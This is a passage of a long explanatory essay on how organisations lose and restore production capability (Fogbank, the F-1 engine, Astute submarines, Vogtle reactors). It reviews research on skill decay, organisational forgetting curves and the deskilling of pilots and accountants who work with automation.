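NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a list of questions and answers from August 2009, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it "did not lose the recipe" but had needed to recreate the capacity to produce the material. It said anyone starting to make something so complex should expect the difficulties it had met, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made the task harder. It also said four times that the new Fogbank was as good as the old, "if not better".

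Some of this disagreement is only about words. A written procedure can survive after everyone who has carried it out is gone. If that happened here, NNSA still had the recipe and GAO was right that it had lost know-how. But NNSA did not answer GAO's more specific point that it had kept few records.

A week earlier, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) had criticised a *Washington Post* article that treated Fogbank as a sign of an untrained workforce and outdated facilities. It argued that bad planning and "managerial incompetence" had done at least as much harm. GAO's evidence supports this. The plant and the warhead were both a year late, and GAO thought the two delays corresponded almost exactly. Poor management explains the delay, but even a perfectly managed programme would have needed a new plant and a long period of relearning, because the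 old plant and its staff had gone.

Neither explanation accounts for the bad batches, which "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, traces to ingredients that were too pure. The original makers' purification method left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody at the time knew this, so nobody recorded the impurity, tested for it or controlled it. The new plant purified its ingredients more thoroughly and got a worse product. Once the team understood why, they worked out how much of the impurity they needed and added it on purpose.

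Collins found something similar with the TEA laser, whose builders did not know which of its features made it work. But a physicist whose laser failed could visit a laboratory where one worked, whereas the old Fogbank plant was gone. Retired workers might have shortened the Fogbank team's search, since the original makers had run into similar failures, but they could not have named the impurity as the cause. The case is therefore weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than its fame suggests, because nobody had ever known the fact about the materials that was lost with the old plant. People who close a working production line may destroy information that they don't know they have.

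Some people also cited the episode as proof that the United States could not keep refurbishing old warheads for ever and should design replacements. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the New Mexico disarmament group NukeWatch, draws the opposite conclusion from the Los Alamos article, arguing that NNSA had simply needed to give Fogbank "some emphasis". That phrase understates the effort, which required a new plant and an emergency programme, with eight years between the plan and the first warhead. But NukeWatch is right that the effort succeeded, and by the end NNSA understood the material better than its original makers had.

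NNSA had trouble with its other refurbishments too. The first, for the W87 warhead, ran about two years late and cost over $300 million more than planned. GAO mainly blamed poor management, but also the difficulty of restarting a production complex that had atrophied. NNSA's review of the W87 refurbishment warned against the attitude that "we did it before so we can do it again", which is what the agency had assumed about Fogbank.

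The B61 bomb contained a plastic that NNSA no longer made. Tests showed that the plastic did not work properly in certain conditions, so the agency tried to develop a better one. The attempt added $11 million to the cost of refurbishing the bombs, and the new plastic would not hold its shape. The military then dropped the 1960s requirement that the bomb work in those conditions, which made the old plastic acceptable. NNSA still had no source of it until it began dismantling retired bombs of a related type and reusing their plastic. It had enough time to do this only because the government had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. NNSA had not recovered the ability to make the plastic, so its supply depended on having old bombs to take apart.

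### The engine that people tried to preserve

Somebody did prepare to restart production of the F-1 engine. Five of these engines lifted the Saturn V off the ground, and they last flew in 1973. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, whose author searched five archives, confirms that none of them holds anything close to a complete set of the rocket's blueprints. It adds that there never was a complete set, contrary to the popular story that NASA lost the blueprints. Each contractor kept its own papers and could throw them away when its contract ended, unless the contract required otherwise.

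Rocketdyne, which built the F-1 engine, took more care. Its "knowledge retention" programme filled twenty volumes with details of the engine, including the valves, injector and assembly. It also recorded interviews with the people who had designed and made the engines, asking which parts were difficult and what tricks they had learned. NASA kept several complete engines in storage, and museums had more.

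In 1992 Rocketdyne estimated that putting an improved version of the F-1 rocket engine, the F-1A, back into production would cost $315 million. That was about 18 per cent of its estimate of the original development cost, $1.77 billion adjusted for inflation. Nearly a third of the $315 million was for test engines and a spare. The company counted 248 people with F-1 experience who were still working, and another 76 who had retired but could come back. It also noted that in 1989 it had restarted a production line for the Delta rocket's engines after 21 years.

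This is the most encouraging estimate in the four cases, but Rocketdyne would have benefited from an order, and its figure apparently left out the special test stands. The estimate also depended on an aging workforce. *Thunder in a bottle*, written fourteen years later, warns that far fewer of those workers were still available.

In 2012 and 2013, a small team at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama tested the gas generator from an F-1 rocket engine. NASA was considering new boosters for a very large rocket, and its younger engineers had little experience with engines that burn kerosene, as the F-1 did. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes how the team studied the old drawings and then took an engine apart. They had to make special tools to open it because the originals were gone. They scanned the parts to make 3D computer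 drawings and 3D-printed some new metal ones. The rubber and plastic seals had hardened or rotted, and the team had to work out how to make new ones because plastics had changed so much since the 1960s.

In January 2013 the engineers fired the F-1's gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel pumps. It worked, and modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s. The engineers also learned things from the old engine that were not in the drawings. Workers had built each F-1 largely by hand, and every one had small peculiarities. In one injector plate, the team could see where somebody had started to drill a hole in the wrong place, stopped, and moved the drill. The makers evidently knew the mistake didn't matter.

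The gas generator produces about 31,000 pounds of force, compared with 1.5 million for the whole engine, so the tests were a long way from restoring the F-1. Firing a complete engine at Marshall would have been hard, because NASA had converted the old test stand to other uses and the nearby city of Huntsville had grown so much that the noise would probably have broken windows. Rocketdyne and a local company, Dynetics, later studied a modernised F-1B with help from some retired Rocketdyne engineers. In 2014 part of the effort moved to another type of engine, and NASA never ordered the F-1B.

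Even the F-1B would not have been a replica. Day points out in *Burning thunder* that manufacturing had changed too much for anyone to build revived Apollo engines as people did in the 1960s. NASA had already revived another engine, the J-2, in a new version called the J-2X. *Thunder in a bottle* suggests that NASA would not even want the original plans, because engineers can now make lighter and stronger parts.

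General technical progress seems to help less when the new product has to match the old one more exactly. NASA wanted a certain amount of thrust, however it was produced, so forty years of progress in welding, materials and computing made up for some of what people had forgotten. With Fogbank, NNSA wanted the same material as before because it could not test a different one in a nuclear explosion, and its better purification method made that material harder to reproduce.

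### Submarines and reactors

Britain builds all its nuclear submarines at one shipyard, in Barrow-in-Furness. The yard's designers had done most of their work on the Vanguard class in the 1980s, and the government did not sign a contract for the next class, Astute, until 1997. By then the yard had shed most of its workforce, and many experienced designers and managers had left. The remaining staff also had to learn 3D computer-aided design, which Britain had never used for a submarine. By 2009 the first three boats were 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget.

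RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the programme in 2011 and attributed much of the trouble to the long gap in design work. It also criticised the government as a customer. The Ministry of Defence had made the contractor responsible for the design while cutting its own technical staff, so neither side had enough people who could tell early on that the work was going wrong. A customer's loss of expertise is easy to overlook because the customer does not build anything. NASA had the same worry when it tested the F-1 parts. Chris Crumbly, a manager there, said that hands-on experience helps make NASA's staff "smart buyers" of what industry sells them.

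The Barrow shipyard recovered partly by bringing in skilled people from abroad. In 2003 the British government put more money into the contract and arranged for help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing nuclear submarines and knew how to do it on a computer. Its designers and managers came to work with the British team. This restored tacit knowledge quickly, but it was possible only because a friendly country had not stopped at the same time.

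The American nuclear industry had a longer gap. In February 2012 regulators approved two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia, their first approval of new construction since 1978. The owners expected to spend about $14 billion and to have the reactors running in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost more than $30 billion in total.

The United States had about a hundred reactors in operation when work at Vogtle began, and the people who operated and regulated them had kept their skills, but few people had ever built one. Before workers could pour the first foundation, inspectors found that they had placed the steel reinforcing bars differently from the approved design, and the owners had to apply for a licence change. A factory in Louisiana was supposed to save time by making large sections indoors, but it delivered them late and with defects.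 The reactor vessels came from South Korea because American industry no longer had the heavy forges to make them. In 2017 Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was responsible for building them, filed for bankruptcy.

The second reactor went better than the first, and Department of Energy officials have said it was much cheaper to build. This is what one would expect if inexperience had been a large part of the problem, since the crews could apply what they had learned on the first reactor.

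### What disappeared first

The table compares the four cases. Their costs are not directly comparable, because some are overruns, one is a total and one is an estimate.

| | Fogbank | F-1 engine | Astute submarines | Vogtle reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gap | About 15 years | About 40 years from last flight to the 2013 tests | About 10 years in design work | More than 30 years between approvals to build |
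| People left | Very few | 324 in 1992, fewer later | A much smaller yard workforce | Operators and regulators, but few builders |
| Records and artefacts left | Few records; old warheads | Partial drawings, interviews, complete engines | Earlier designs; submarines in service | Earlier designs; working reactors |
| Plant and suppliers left | A pilot plant | The company, but not the tooling | The shipyard and a reduced supply chain | Foreign forges; few experienced American suppliers |
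| Time to restore | 8 years from plan to first warhead, about 2 of them relearning production | Nobody restarted production | First three boats nearly 5 years late | About 7 years late |
| Cost | $69 million more than planned | $315 million, estimated in 1992 | £1.35 billion over budget for three boats | More than $30 billion, against $14 billion planned |
| What proved missing | The plant, experienced staff, and a fact about an impurity | Special tools, seals, a test stand, experience with kerosene engines | Designers, managers, and engineers at the ministry | Builders, a finished design, reliable suppliers of large parts |

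Specialised plant seems to be lost before skilled people or documents. The makers of the Saturn V scrapped its tooling within a few years of the last flights, while Rocketdyne could still find hundreds of experienced people about two decades later. The government dismantled the Fogbank plant during the 1990s, also within a few years of the end of production. Plant goes first because it takes up space and often has no other use, as with a frame built to hold a fuel tank ten metres wide. Skilled people can find other work and still remember the old job for a while, and boxes of paper are cheap to store. Barrow is an exception, because it kept its yard for the submarines the Navy still wanted but lost its designers first.

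Suppliers are harder to track because they disappear without anyone at the main company deciding that they should. A firm that makes a special plastic or forging will drop it when the orders stop, and the customer may not find out until it tries to buy more. The F-1 team had this problem with seals, and NNSA had it with the B61 plastic. In each case the main organisation still existed and had the old part, but could not buy another.

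The objects themselves last longest. There were still F-1 engines to take apart after forty years, and retired bombs to strip for plastic. But surviving objects can mislead people about whether anyone can still make them. In 2005 the United States had a hundred working reactors and thousands of warheads, and an observer might reasonably have assumed that the country could make more. Using and maintaining a machine keeps some skills alive, but not the skills needed to build it.

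Good records don't seem to change this order, though they make a restart less risky. Workers at Rocky Flats, the closed plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads, documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that it still uses those records to make decisions. But the laboratory also needs somewhere to make the cores. GAO later checked whether NNSA had learned to coordinate new plants with the warheads that depended on them, and closed the recommendation as "not implemented". Its more recent reviews had found continuing problems in building and modernising facilities, including those for plutonium, uranium, lithium, high explosives and microelectronics.

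### How much was forgetting?

All these projects would probably have had problems even without a gap in production. Vogtle used a new reactor design that Westinghouse had not finished detailing when construction began. Regulators had also introduced a rule about aircraft crashes, which required changes. China provides a rough comparison because it built reactors of the same design while its nuclear construction industry was busy. Its first ones were also years late, so the new design must account for some of the delay at Vogtle. They cost far less, however, and American inexperience may be part of the reason, along with wages, financing and many other factors. Astute had new software and an untried division of responsibility between ministry and contractor. No one has convincingly separated these causes from the loss of skill, and it may not be possible with so few cases.

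The cost accounts are also poor. NNSA's estimate for the whole W76 programme rose from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion in a single year and fell to $2.7 billion the next, because the agency kept changing the number of warheads it planned to refurbish and the way it counted overheads. The $69 million for Fogbank would not show up in those totals, and GAO could identify it only by looking at the material separately.

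A more serious problem is that these four cases are not a fair sample. Smooth restarts attract no auditors, and hardly anyone has written about the Delta engine line, so restarts look harder than they are. On the other hand, many organisations must have considered a restart, looked at the likely cost and bought something else, rarely leaving a public record. Others give up partway through. The owners of two reactors in South Carolina, with the same design and contractor as Vogtle, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. If Vogtle's owners had also given up, there would be no restoration time to report for the United States.

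Some writers doubt that societies lose many technologies. *Technically Lost* recounts Étienne Fortier-Dubois's argument that very few technologies have flourished and then disappeared without anyone recovering or matching them. It notes that proposed examples, even 8-track players, usually turn out to survive somewhere, but it also asks whether the fragmentary historical record hides some losses. *we rarely lose technology* argues that losing nuclear fission would require every book and file explaining it to vanish and everyone who understood it to die or forget. None of the four capabilities came close to being lost by that standard, which applies to humanity as a whole and sets no deadline. The Navy, however, wanted its warheads in 2008, and being able in principle to work out the knowledge again did not help it meet that date.

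## How fast do people and organisations forget what they no longer practise?

Forgetting is hard to measure in restarted factories because so many other things go wrong in them. Psychologists measure it by training people in a task and testing them again after a period without practice. Economists look for it in the records of shipyards and aircraft factories whose output rose and fell. The psychologists' figures vary, but they mostly show skills fading over months. The economists disagree much more, and one of them thinks the best-known case of forgetting in an industry may not have involved any forgetting.

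### What individuals lose

The best-known summary of the psychological research is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 earlier articles. To compare tasks as different as typing and a simulated Moon landing, they expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much the people in a group differ from one another. According to Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), they found that people who had gone less than a day without practice lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations), while people who had gone a year or more lost 1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 leaves the average trainee at a level that about 92 per cent of the group exceeded when training ended.

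The figure for a year or more is based on only about four results, or 2 per cent of the total. Just over half of the 189 results came from gaps of a week or less. Arthur and colleagues also sorted the gaps into categories of very unequal width. One ran from 181 to 365 days, so a reader cannot tell whether people lost most of the skill early or late in that half-year.

Wang and colleagues (2013) covered only training that organisations might give their staff and laboratory tasks meant to resemble it. Only eight articles appear in both analyses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, the dissertation behind their work, reports an average loss of 0.38 across 111 results, with 0.08 for gaps of less than a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 for longer ones. The losses did not rise steadily with time, although the length of the gap still mattered after allowing for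 differences between tasks. Tatel gives their figure for gaps of roughly three to six months as 0.71 and notes that they had no results beyond 180 days.

Tatel's own analysis has far more data, partly because medical researchers have recently begun to test students and doctors over months and years. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers only skills that involve movement and treats time as continuous instead of dividing it into categories. The loss grew by 0.08 of a standard deviation per month when researchers scored accuracy, and by 0.06 when they scored speed or a mixture of the two. Over a year, that is about 1.0 and 0.7 standard deviations, so these skills seem to fade more slowly than the 1998 figure implied.

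The same analysis also compares the losses with people's original gains from training, which is easier to interpret. People lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Tatel's dissertation estimates that the whole gain disappears after one to two and a half years.

These numbers don't show whether someone can still do the job. If a task has a pass mark, a moderate average loss may leave nearly everyone above it or nearly everyone below it. Tatel cites one study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

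### Which skills fade fastest

Arthur and colleagues found that accuracy fell about three times as much as speed, with average losses of 1.02 and 0.33. Tatel doubts that the two are comparable, because people can trade speed for accuracy. For example, a nurse who has not placed a breathing tube for a year may work slowly to avoid mistakes, so a researcher who timed the nurse would record a decline that might not appear in a count of errors.

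The mental part of a task also seems to fade faster than the physical part. In Wang and colleagues' data, the greatest losses came in tasks that demanded a moderate amount of thought and little physical effort, and the smallest in tasks that demanded the reverse. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fits a curve to the 1998 results and arrives at half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. These are easy to misread. The curve has the form

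loss after time *t* = *A*(1 − e^(−*mt*)),

where *A* is the most that people ever lose and *m* sets how fast they lose it. The half-life is the time it takes to reach half of *A*, so someone whose cognitive skill has a half-life of 48 days has not lost half of the skill by day 48. The equation also assumes that forgetting slows down and eventually levels off. Tatel's estimates assume a constant loss each month. With so few studies of long gaps, the data can't say much about which is right after several years.

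For *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), Charles Bailey paid 35 people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical apparatus. The task required both remembering a sequence of steps and continuously controlling a movement. The participants came back up to 114 days later and did it again for about four hours. Bailey concluded that people may forget very little of a continuous-control skill, such as riding a bicycle, but a considerable amount of a procedure, such as operating a computer. How much the participants forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how quickly they had learned.

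The bicycle is also Polanyi's standard example of a skill that nobody can put into words. So at least one kind of tacit knowledge is unusually durable, while the order of steps in a procedure, which anyone could write down, fades quickly. This helps a little in restoring a lapsed skill, because a checklist can supply the forgotten steps. It is less clear whether a weapons designer's judgement, which is tacit but almost entirely mental, lasts as well. Most of the tasks in the older research came from psychology laboratories or military training, and probably few of the participants had anything close to a designer's ten years of practice. Surgical trainees returning from a period of research, and the surgeons who supervise them, report that the trainees' complex technical skills have declined, though these reports are impressions rather than measurements.

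### Relearning is quicker than learning

A low score after a long break does not mean that the person is back where they started. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, noticed that a list he could no longer recite took him less time to learn again. Psychologists call the difference "savings", and usually express it as a proportion:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn.

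The first studies of savings in practical skills had very few subjects, and some experimenters tested themselves. Tatel describes one in which a psychologist named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days. If those 11 days brought him back to his old standard, his savings in practice days were 78 per cent. Swift also taught two people to juggle, and tested one of them again six years later. Hill practised typing daily for five months, then tested how fast he could recover the skill after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these experiments usually did worse on their first attempts than they had at the end of training, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

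Savings also complicate the measurements in the meta-analyses. If researchers average several attempts, some of the relearning happens during the test, and the loss looks smaller than it was on the first attempt. Tatel wants researchers to report the first-attempt loss and the relearning separately. Someone who asks whether a skill can be recovered probably cares more about relearning time, but most of the research is about scores.

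Some safety rules seem to assume that people relearn a lapsed skill faster than they first learned it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a US rule that requires licensed reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short can return to duty after 40 hours of supervised shift work. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Regulators evidently don't trust an unpractised operator to take over at once, but they think a week under supervision is enough to restore most of the lost skill.

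This favours reversibility, but only while people who once learned the skill are still available. A lapsed practitioner may need only a fraction of the original training time to recover it, but cannot pass that advantage on to a recruit. The 324 people with F-1 experience whom Rocketdyne counted in 1992 would not have had to start from the beginning, whereas the Fogbank team had almost nobody with comparable experience. A trade that has stopped could therefore probably restart fairly quickly as long as enough of its former workers are alive, willing and fit to work, even if all of them would fail a test of it today. The evidence for gaps of decades is thin, however. It comes mainly from a handful of people who typed or juggled, skills that can be relearned without a supplier, a factory or a team of colleagues.

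### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

Organisations get better with practice too. As Benkard recounts in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that the more aeroplanes a factory had built, the less labour each new one took. The usual equation is

*L* = *aK*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the labour needed for the next unit, *K* is the factory's experience, and *a* and *b* are constants. In the traditional version, *K* is simply the number of units the factory has ever built. Wright's estimate of *b* was about 0.32, which means that labour falls by 20 per cent each time experience doubles. If the 100th plane takes 100,000 hours, the 200th takes 80,000 and the 400th takes 64,000.

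*K* can only grow in this version. A factory that closed for ten years would reopen exactly as efficient as it was on its last day, and nobody believes that. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple therefore let experience wear away:

*K*(*t*) = *λK*(*t*−1) + *q*(*t*−1).

Here *q* is a month's output and *λ* (lambda) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *λ* is 1, no experience is lost, and the equation reduces to the traditional one. If *λ* is 0.9, a ship that the yard finished a year ago counts for 28 per cent as much as one it has just finished.

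Argote, Beckman and Epple applied the equation to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. The yards suited the study because they built many nearly identical ships and started at different times. The physicist César Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on his 2025 book, says the study found that the yards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge every month.

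Suppose a yard forgets at the fastest rate in that range, so that *λ* is 0.75, and then gets no orders for a year. With no new output, it keeps 0.75^12, or about 3 per cent, of its experience. If *λ* is 0.95, it keeps 0.95^12, or about 54 per cent. The difference is this large because the loss compounds every month.

### Did the shipbuilders forget anything?

Later researchers have put *λ* much closer to 0.95 than to 0.75. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) re-estimated the rate of forgetting from the original records in the US National Archives. These better records let Thompson account for changes in the mix of ships the yards built and try other forms of the learning curve. Thompson concluded that the yards forgot far more slowly than earlier estimates suggested, and that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimates at 3 to 6 per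 cent a month and says a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is correct at 6 per cent a month, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years.

Benkard studied production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars. The airline business was so unstable in the 1970s that Lockheed built as few as four planes in one year and as many as 42 in another. These swings help economists separate learning from forgetting. Military contracts usually produce steady output, and then a factory that learns at 20 per cent and forgets nothing looks much like one that learns at 25 per cent and forgets a little.

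For the first 112 planes, Lockheed followed a classic learning curve. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about one-sixth as much as the first. Labour per plane then rose, with a late peak at plane 181 in March 1980. The traditional equation cannot produce such a rise because it assumes that every plane adds to experience. When Benkard let experience depreciate, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters. The best estimates of *λ* were between 0.952 and 0.960. At 0.96, Lockheed would have kept 61 per cent of its experience over a year.

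The table shows what each estimate would mean for a producer that stopped completely. The labour figures assume Wright's 20 per cent learning curve.

| Experience kept each month | Source of the estimate | Left after one idle year | Extra labour for the next unit | Left after five idle years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, fastest forgetting | 3% | about 200% | almost none |
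| 85% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, slowest forgetting | 14% | 87% | almost none |
| 94% | Thompson, as Hidalgo reports it, fastest | 48% | 27% | 2% |
| 96% | Benkard | 61% | 17% | 9% |
| 97% | Thompson, as Hidalgo reports it, slowest | 69% | 12% | 16% |
| 100% | Thompson, if the true rate is zero | 100% | none | 100% |

Estimates of the labour needed to build the next ship after one idle year range from no more than before to three times as much. The rates of forgetting in the table differ less in their effect after five years, when all of them leave less than a fifth of the experience. Researchers still disagree about whether any real forgetting occurred.

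A fast rate of forgetting also implies a fast recovery. If a yard builds *q* ships a month for long enough, its experience settles at *q*/(1 − *λ*), where each month's learning just replaces what it forgets. If the yard then stops for a year and builds at its old rate for the next, it gets back to 97 per cent of its old experience with *λ* at 0.75, but only 75 per cent with *λ* at 0.95. The yard that forgets quickly was relying mostly on its last few months of work, which it can replace in a few months. The high estimate of forgetting is therefore less discouraging for reversibility than it looks. But the calculation assumes that the yard can return to its old output at once, and the restarts at Y-12 and Barrow suggest that this is often the hardest part.

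### Some of the forgetting may be something else

Three other economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, think Benkard's estimate is too high, for reasons described in *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011). Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and knew of assembly-line problems that earlier researchers had left out. Parts ran short, and airlines with grounded aircraft sometimes demanded that the factory pull parts out of unfinished planes. When the three economists included such problems in their equations, they could explain the costs of the company's MD-80 aircraft very closely without any organisational forgetting. For the TriStar, they had to use a substitute for missing figures on parts shortages, but forgetting again seemed less important.

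They also looked at costs around strikes, when managers took production workers' places on the line. Costs at both companies rose slightly and then returned to normal. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same workers came back after the strike with their savings from earlier learning intact, and the managers had never left. Benkard attributed the forgetting at Lockheed mostly to people who did not come back, and a strike doesn't test that explanation.

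Lockheed was probably prone to this kind of forgetting because it laid people off when orders fell and often could not get them back when orders rose. Its union contract also gave senior workers the right to move into better jobs as they opened, or to displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could shift as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Labour per plane peaked when output was high again, which fits a factory where many people were new to their tasks. Benkard points out that an organisation can "forget" in this sense even if no individual has forgotten anything.

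Restoration depends heavily on which of these happened. A firm can quickly retrain welders who are out of practice, but if they have moved to another state, it has to try to rehire them or else train beginners. *λ* might be the same in both cases. Benkard suggests that companies could raise *λ* by avoiding layoffs or by arranging in advance to rehire people, which would make the rate of forgetting partly a management decision.

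Changes in the product can also look like forgetting. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version of the TriStar with a shorter fuselage. Benkard estimated that only about 70 per cent of the company's experience carried over to it, so the first one took about 25 per cent more labour than another plane of the old kind. Labour per plane was already rising when the new model arrived. An analyst who ignored the change would attribute some of the extra hours to forgetting, and Benkard's estimate of the monthly loss of experience rises from 4.0 to 4.8 per cent when he treats all the planes as the same. The error is modest for two versions of one aircraft, but it could be much larger for a wartime yard whose mix of ships was changing and whose records nobody had examined closely.

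The shipbuilders may have learned less than their productivity gains suggest. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that output per worker rose as the yard added equipment and as quality fell, with ships becoming more likely to develop fractures serious enough to endanger their crews. If new equipment and hasty work account for part of the learning curve, then *K* measured more than know-how, and a later fall in productivity need not mean that know-how had been lost.

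### Slower is not the same as unable

All of these estimates measure labour hours per unit. They track lost productivity, and a producer can lose much of its productivity and still be able to make the product. Lockheed never stopped delivering TriStars, and in the year when its labour per plane peaked again, it was building them at close to its fastest rate since the recession. Even if Lockheed had forgotten everything, the learning curve would only have returned it to the labour needed for its first plane, which it had managed to build with six times as much labour as its most efficient one.

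This is reassuring only while the rest of the capability is in place. Lockheed built its first TriStar with a new plant, working suppliers, and a staff who knew how to build other aircraft. The learning curve assumes all of that. It also cannot represent what happened with Fogbank, where the plant could produce batches but they were no good. Managers would have learned little from hours per unit about an impurity that nobody knew was missing. Forgetting affects quality as well as cost. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car maker and shows that forgetting reduced the gains. But those suppliers, too, were still in business and making parts.

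The estimates therefore come almost entirely from organisations that slowed down, so applying them to a stoppage of ten or twenty years assumes that the same *λ* holds far outside the data. They also come from few industries. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented organisational forgetting only in ships, aircraft and service franchises, which all rely heavily on individual workers' skill and have high turnover. In a chemical plant or a chip factory, much of the learning consists of engineers' adjustments to the process, which stay in the equipment when people leave. Such a plant would probably lose knowledge more slowly while it is running, but lose a great deal at once if it is scrapped.

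Even a rough estimate of how fast people forget can help an organisation decide how much skill to keep in reserve. Gan and Gan consider an organisation whose staff must take over if an automated checker fails. If the staff lose 10 per cent of their ability in each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation must start with 37 per cent more ability than it needs, because 1/0.9^3 is about 1.37. By the same arithmetic, a loss of 5 per cent per period requires a reserve of 17 per cent, and a loss of 25 per cent requires 137 per cent. An organisation that doesn't know its own rate could easily keep far too little in reserve and would find out only when the checker failed.

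## What happens to people's skills when AI does the work?

Most people in the forgetting studies had stopped doing a task altogether. People who work with automation usually keep their jobs and occasionally have to take over from the machine. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with this arrangement, which she called an irony of automation. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Routine work is also practice, so when a machine takes it over, people get rusty at handling the unusual cases the machine cannot.

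Many reports on AI and skill confuse deskilling with never-skilling. Deskilling means that a person's existing skill declines because a machine now does the work. Never-skilling means that a person never acquires the skill because a machine did the work they would have learned it from. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the remedy for deskilling as straightforward in principle, since people can go back to doing the work themselves. Someone who never had the skill needs the whole training.

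### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots worked with capable automation decades before office workers did. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The researchers tested hand-flying separately from thinking skills because of a 1971 experiment in which other researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months, and retested them. Those pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether automation had a similar effect on pilots who still flew every week.

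The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) switched off. When they flew an arrival with both off, they strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed on 15 per cent of occasions, against 8 per cent with the autopilot on, a difference that could have been due to chance. They sometimes did worse with partial automation than with almost none. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only twice out of 32 with both off. Some of their errors therefore probably came from mixing manual and automatic control rather than from a decline in hand-flying skill.

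The pilots had more serious trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using older radio beacons. They had all learned to do this in training, but none had practised it recently. Although all but one could still tune in a beacon, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 32 cases, and the average miss was 4,686 feet. The researchers had also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, and some pilots had difficulty recognising the faults without it.

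Every couple of minutes an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent of the time when they did nearly everything by hand. Their performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The study can't show that inattention caused the decline, because it had 16 volunteers and no earlier tests of the same people. The results fit the evidence that the mental part of a task fades faster than the physical part.

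An accounting firm lost a skill more completely, also without any AI. For more than a decade it had used conventional software to keep its clients' fixed-asset accounts, which track things like buildings and machinery. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, when the firm dropped the software during a major reorganisation, its accountants could not do the work, which caused serious problems for clients. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case. Their fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), argues that reliance on the software had made both the staff and the organisation complacent. The accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, let their competence slip, and stopped properly assessing the results.

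Workers and managers may not notice this erosion while the software is running. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the most visible way AI can harm skill, because people's scores fall on assessments they used to pass. But the decline shows only if someone tests them without the AI, and at the accounting firm this seems to have happened only after the software was gone. Rinta-Kahila (2024) recounts that even then, the team's manager thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed complacency for catching everyone off guard.

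This evidence comes from one firm, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the software arrived. Some staff probably joined later and never learned to do the work by hand. If so, the firm suffered from never-skilling as well as deskilling, and the two would have looked the same to its managers.

### Nineteen endoscopists

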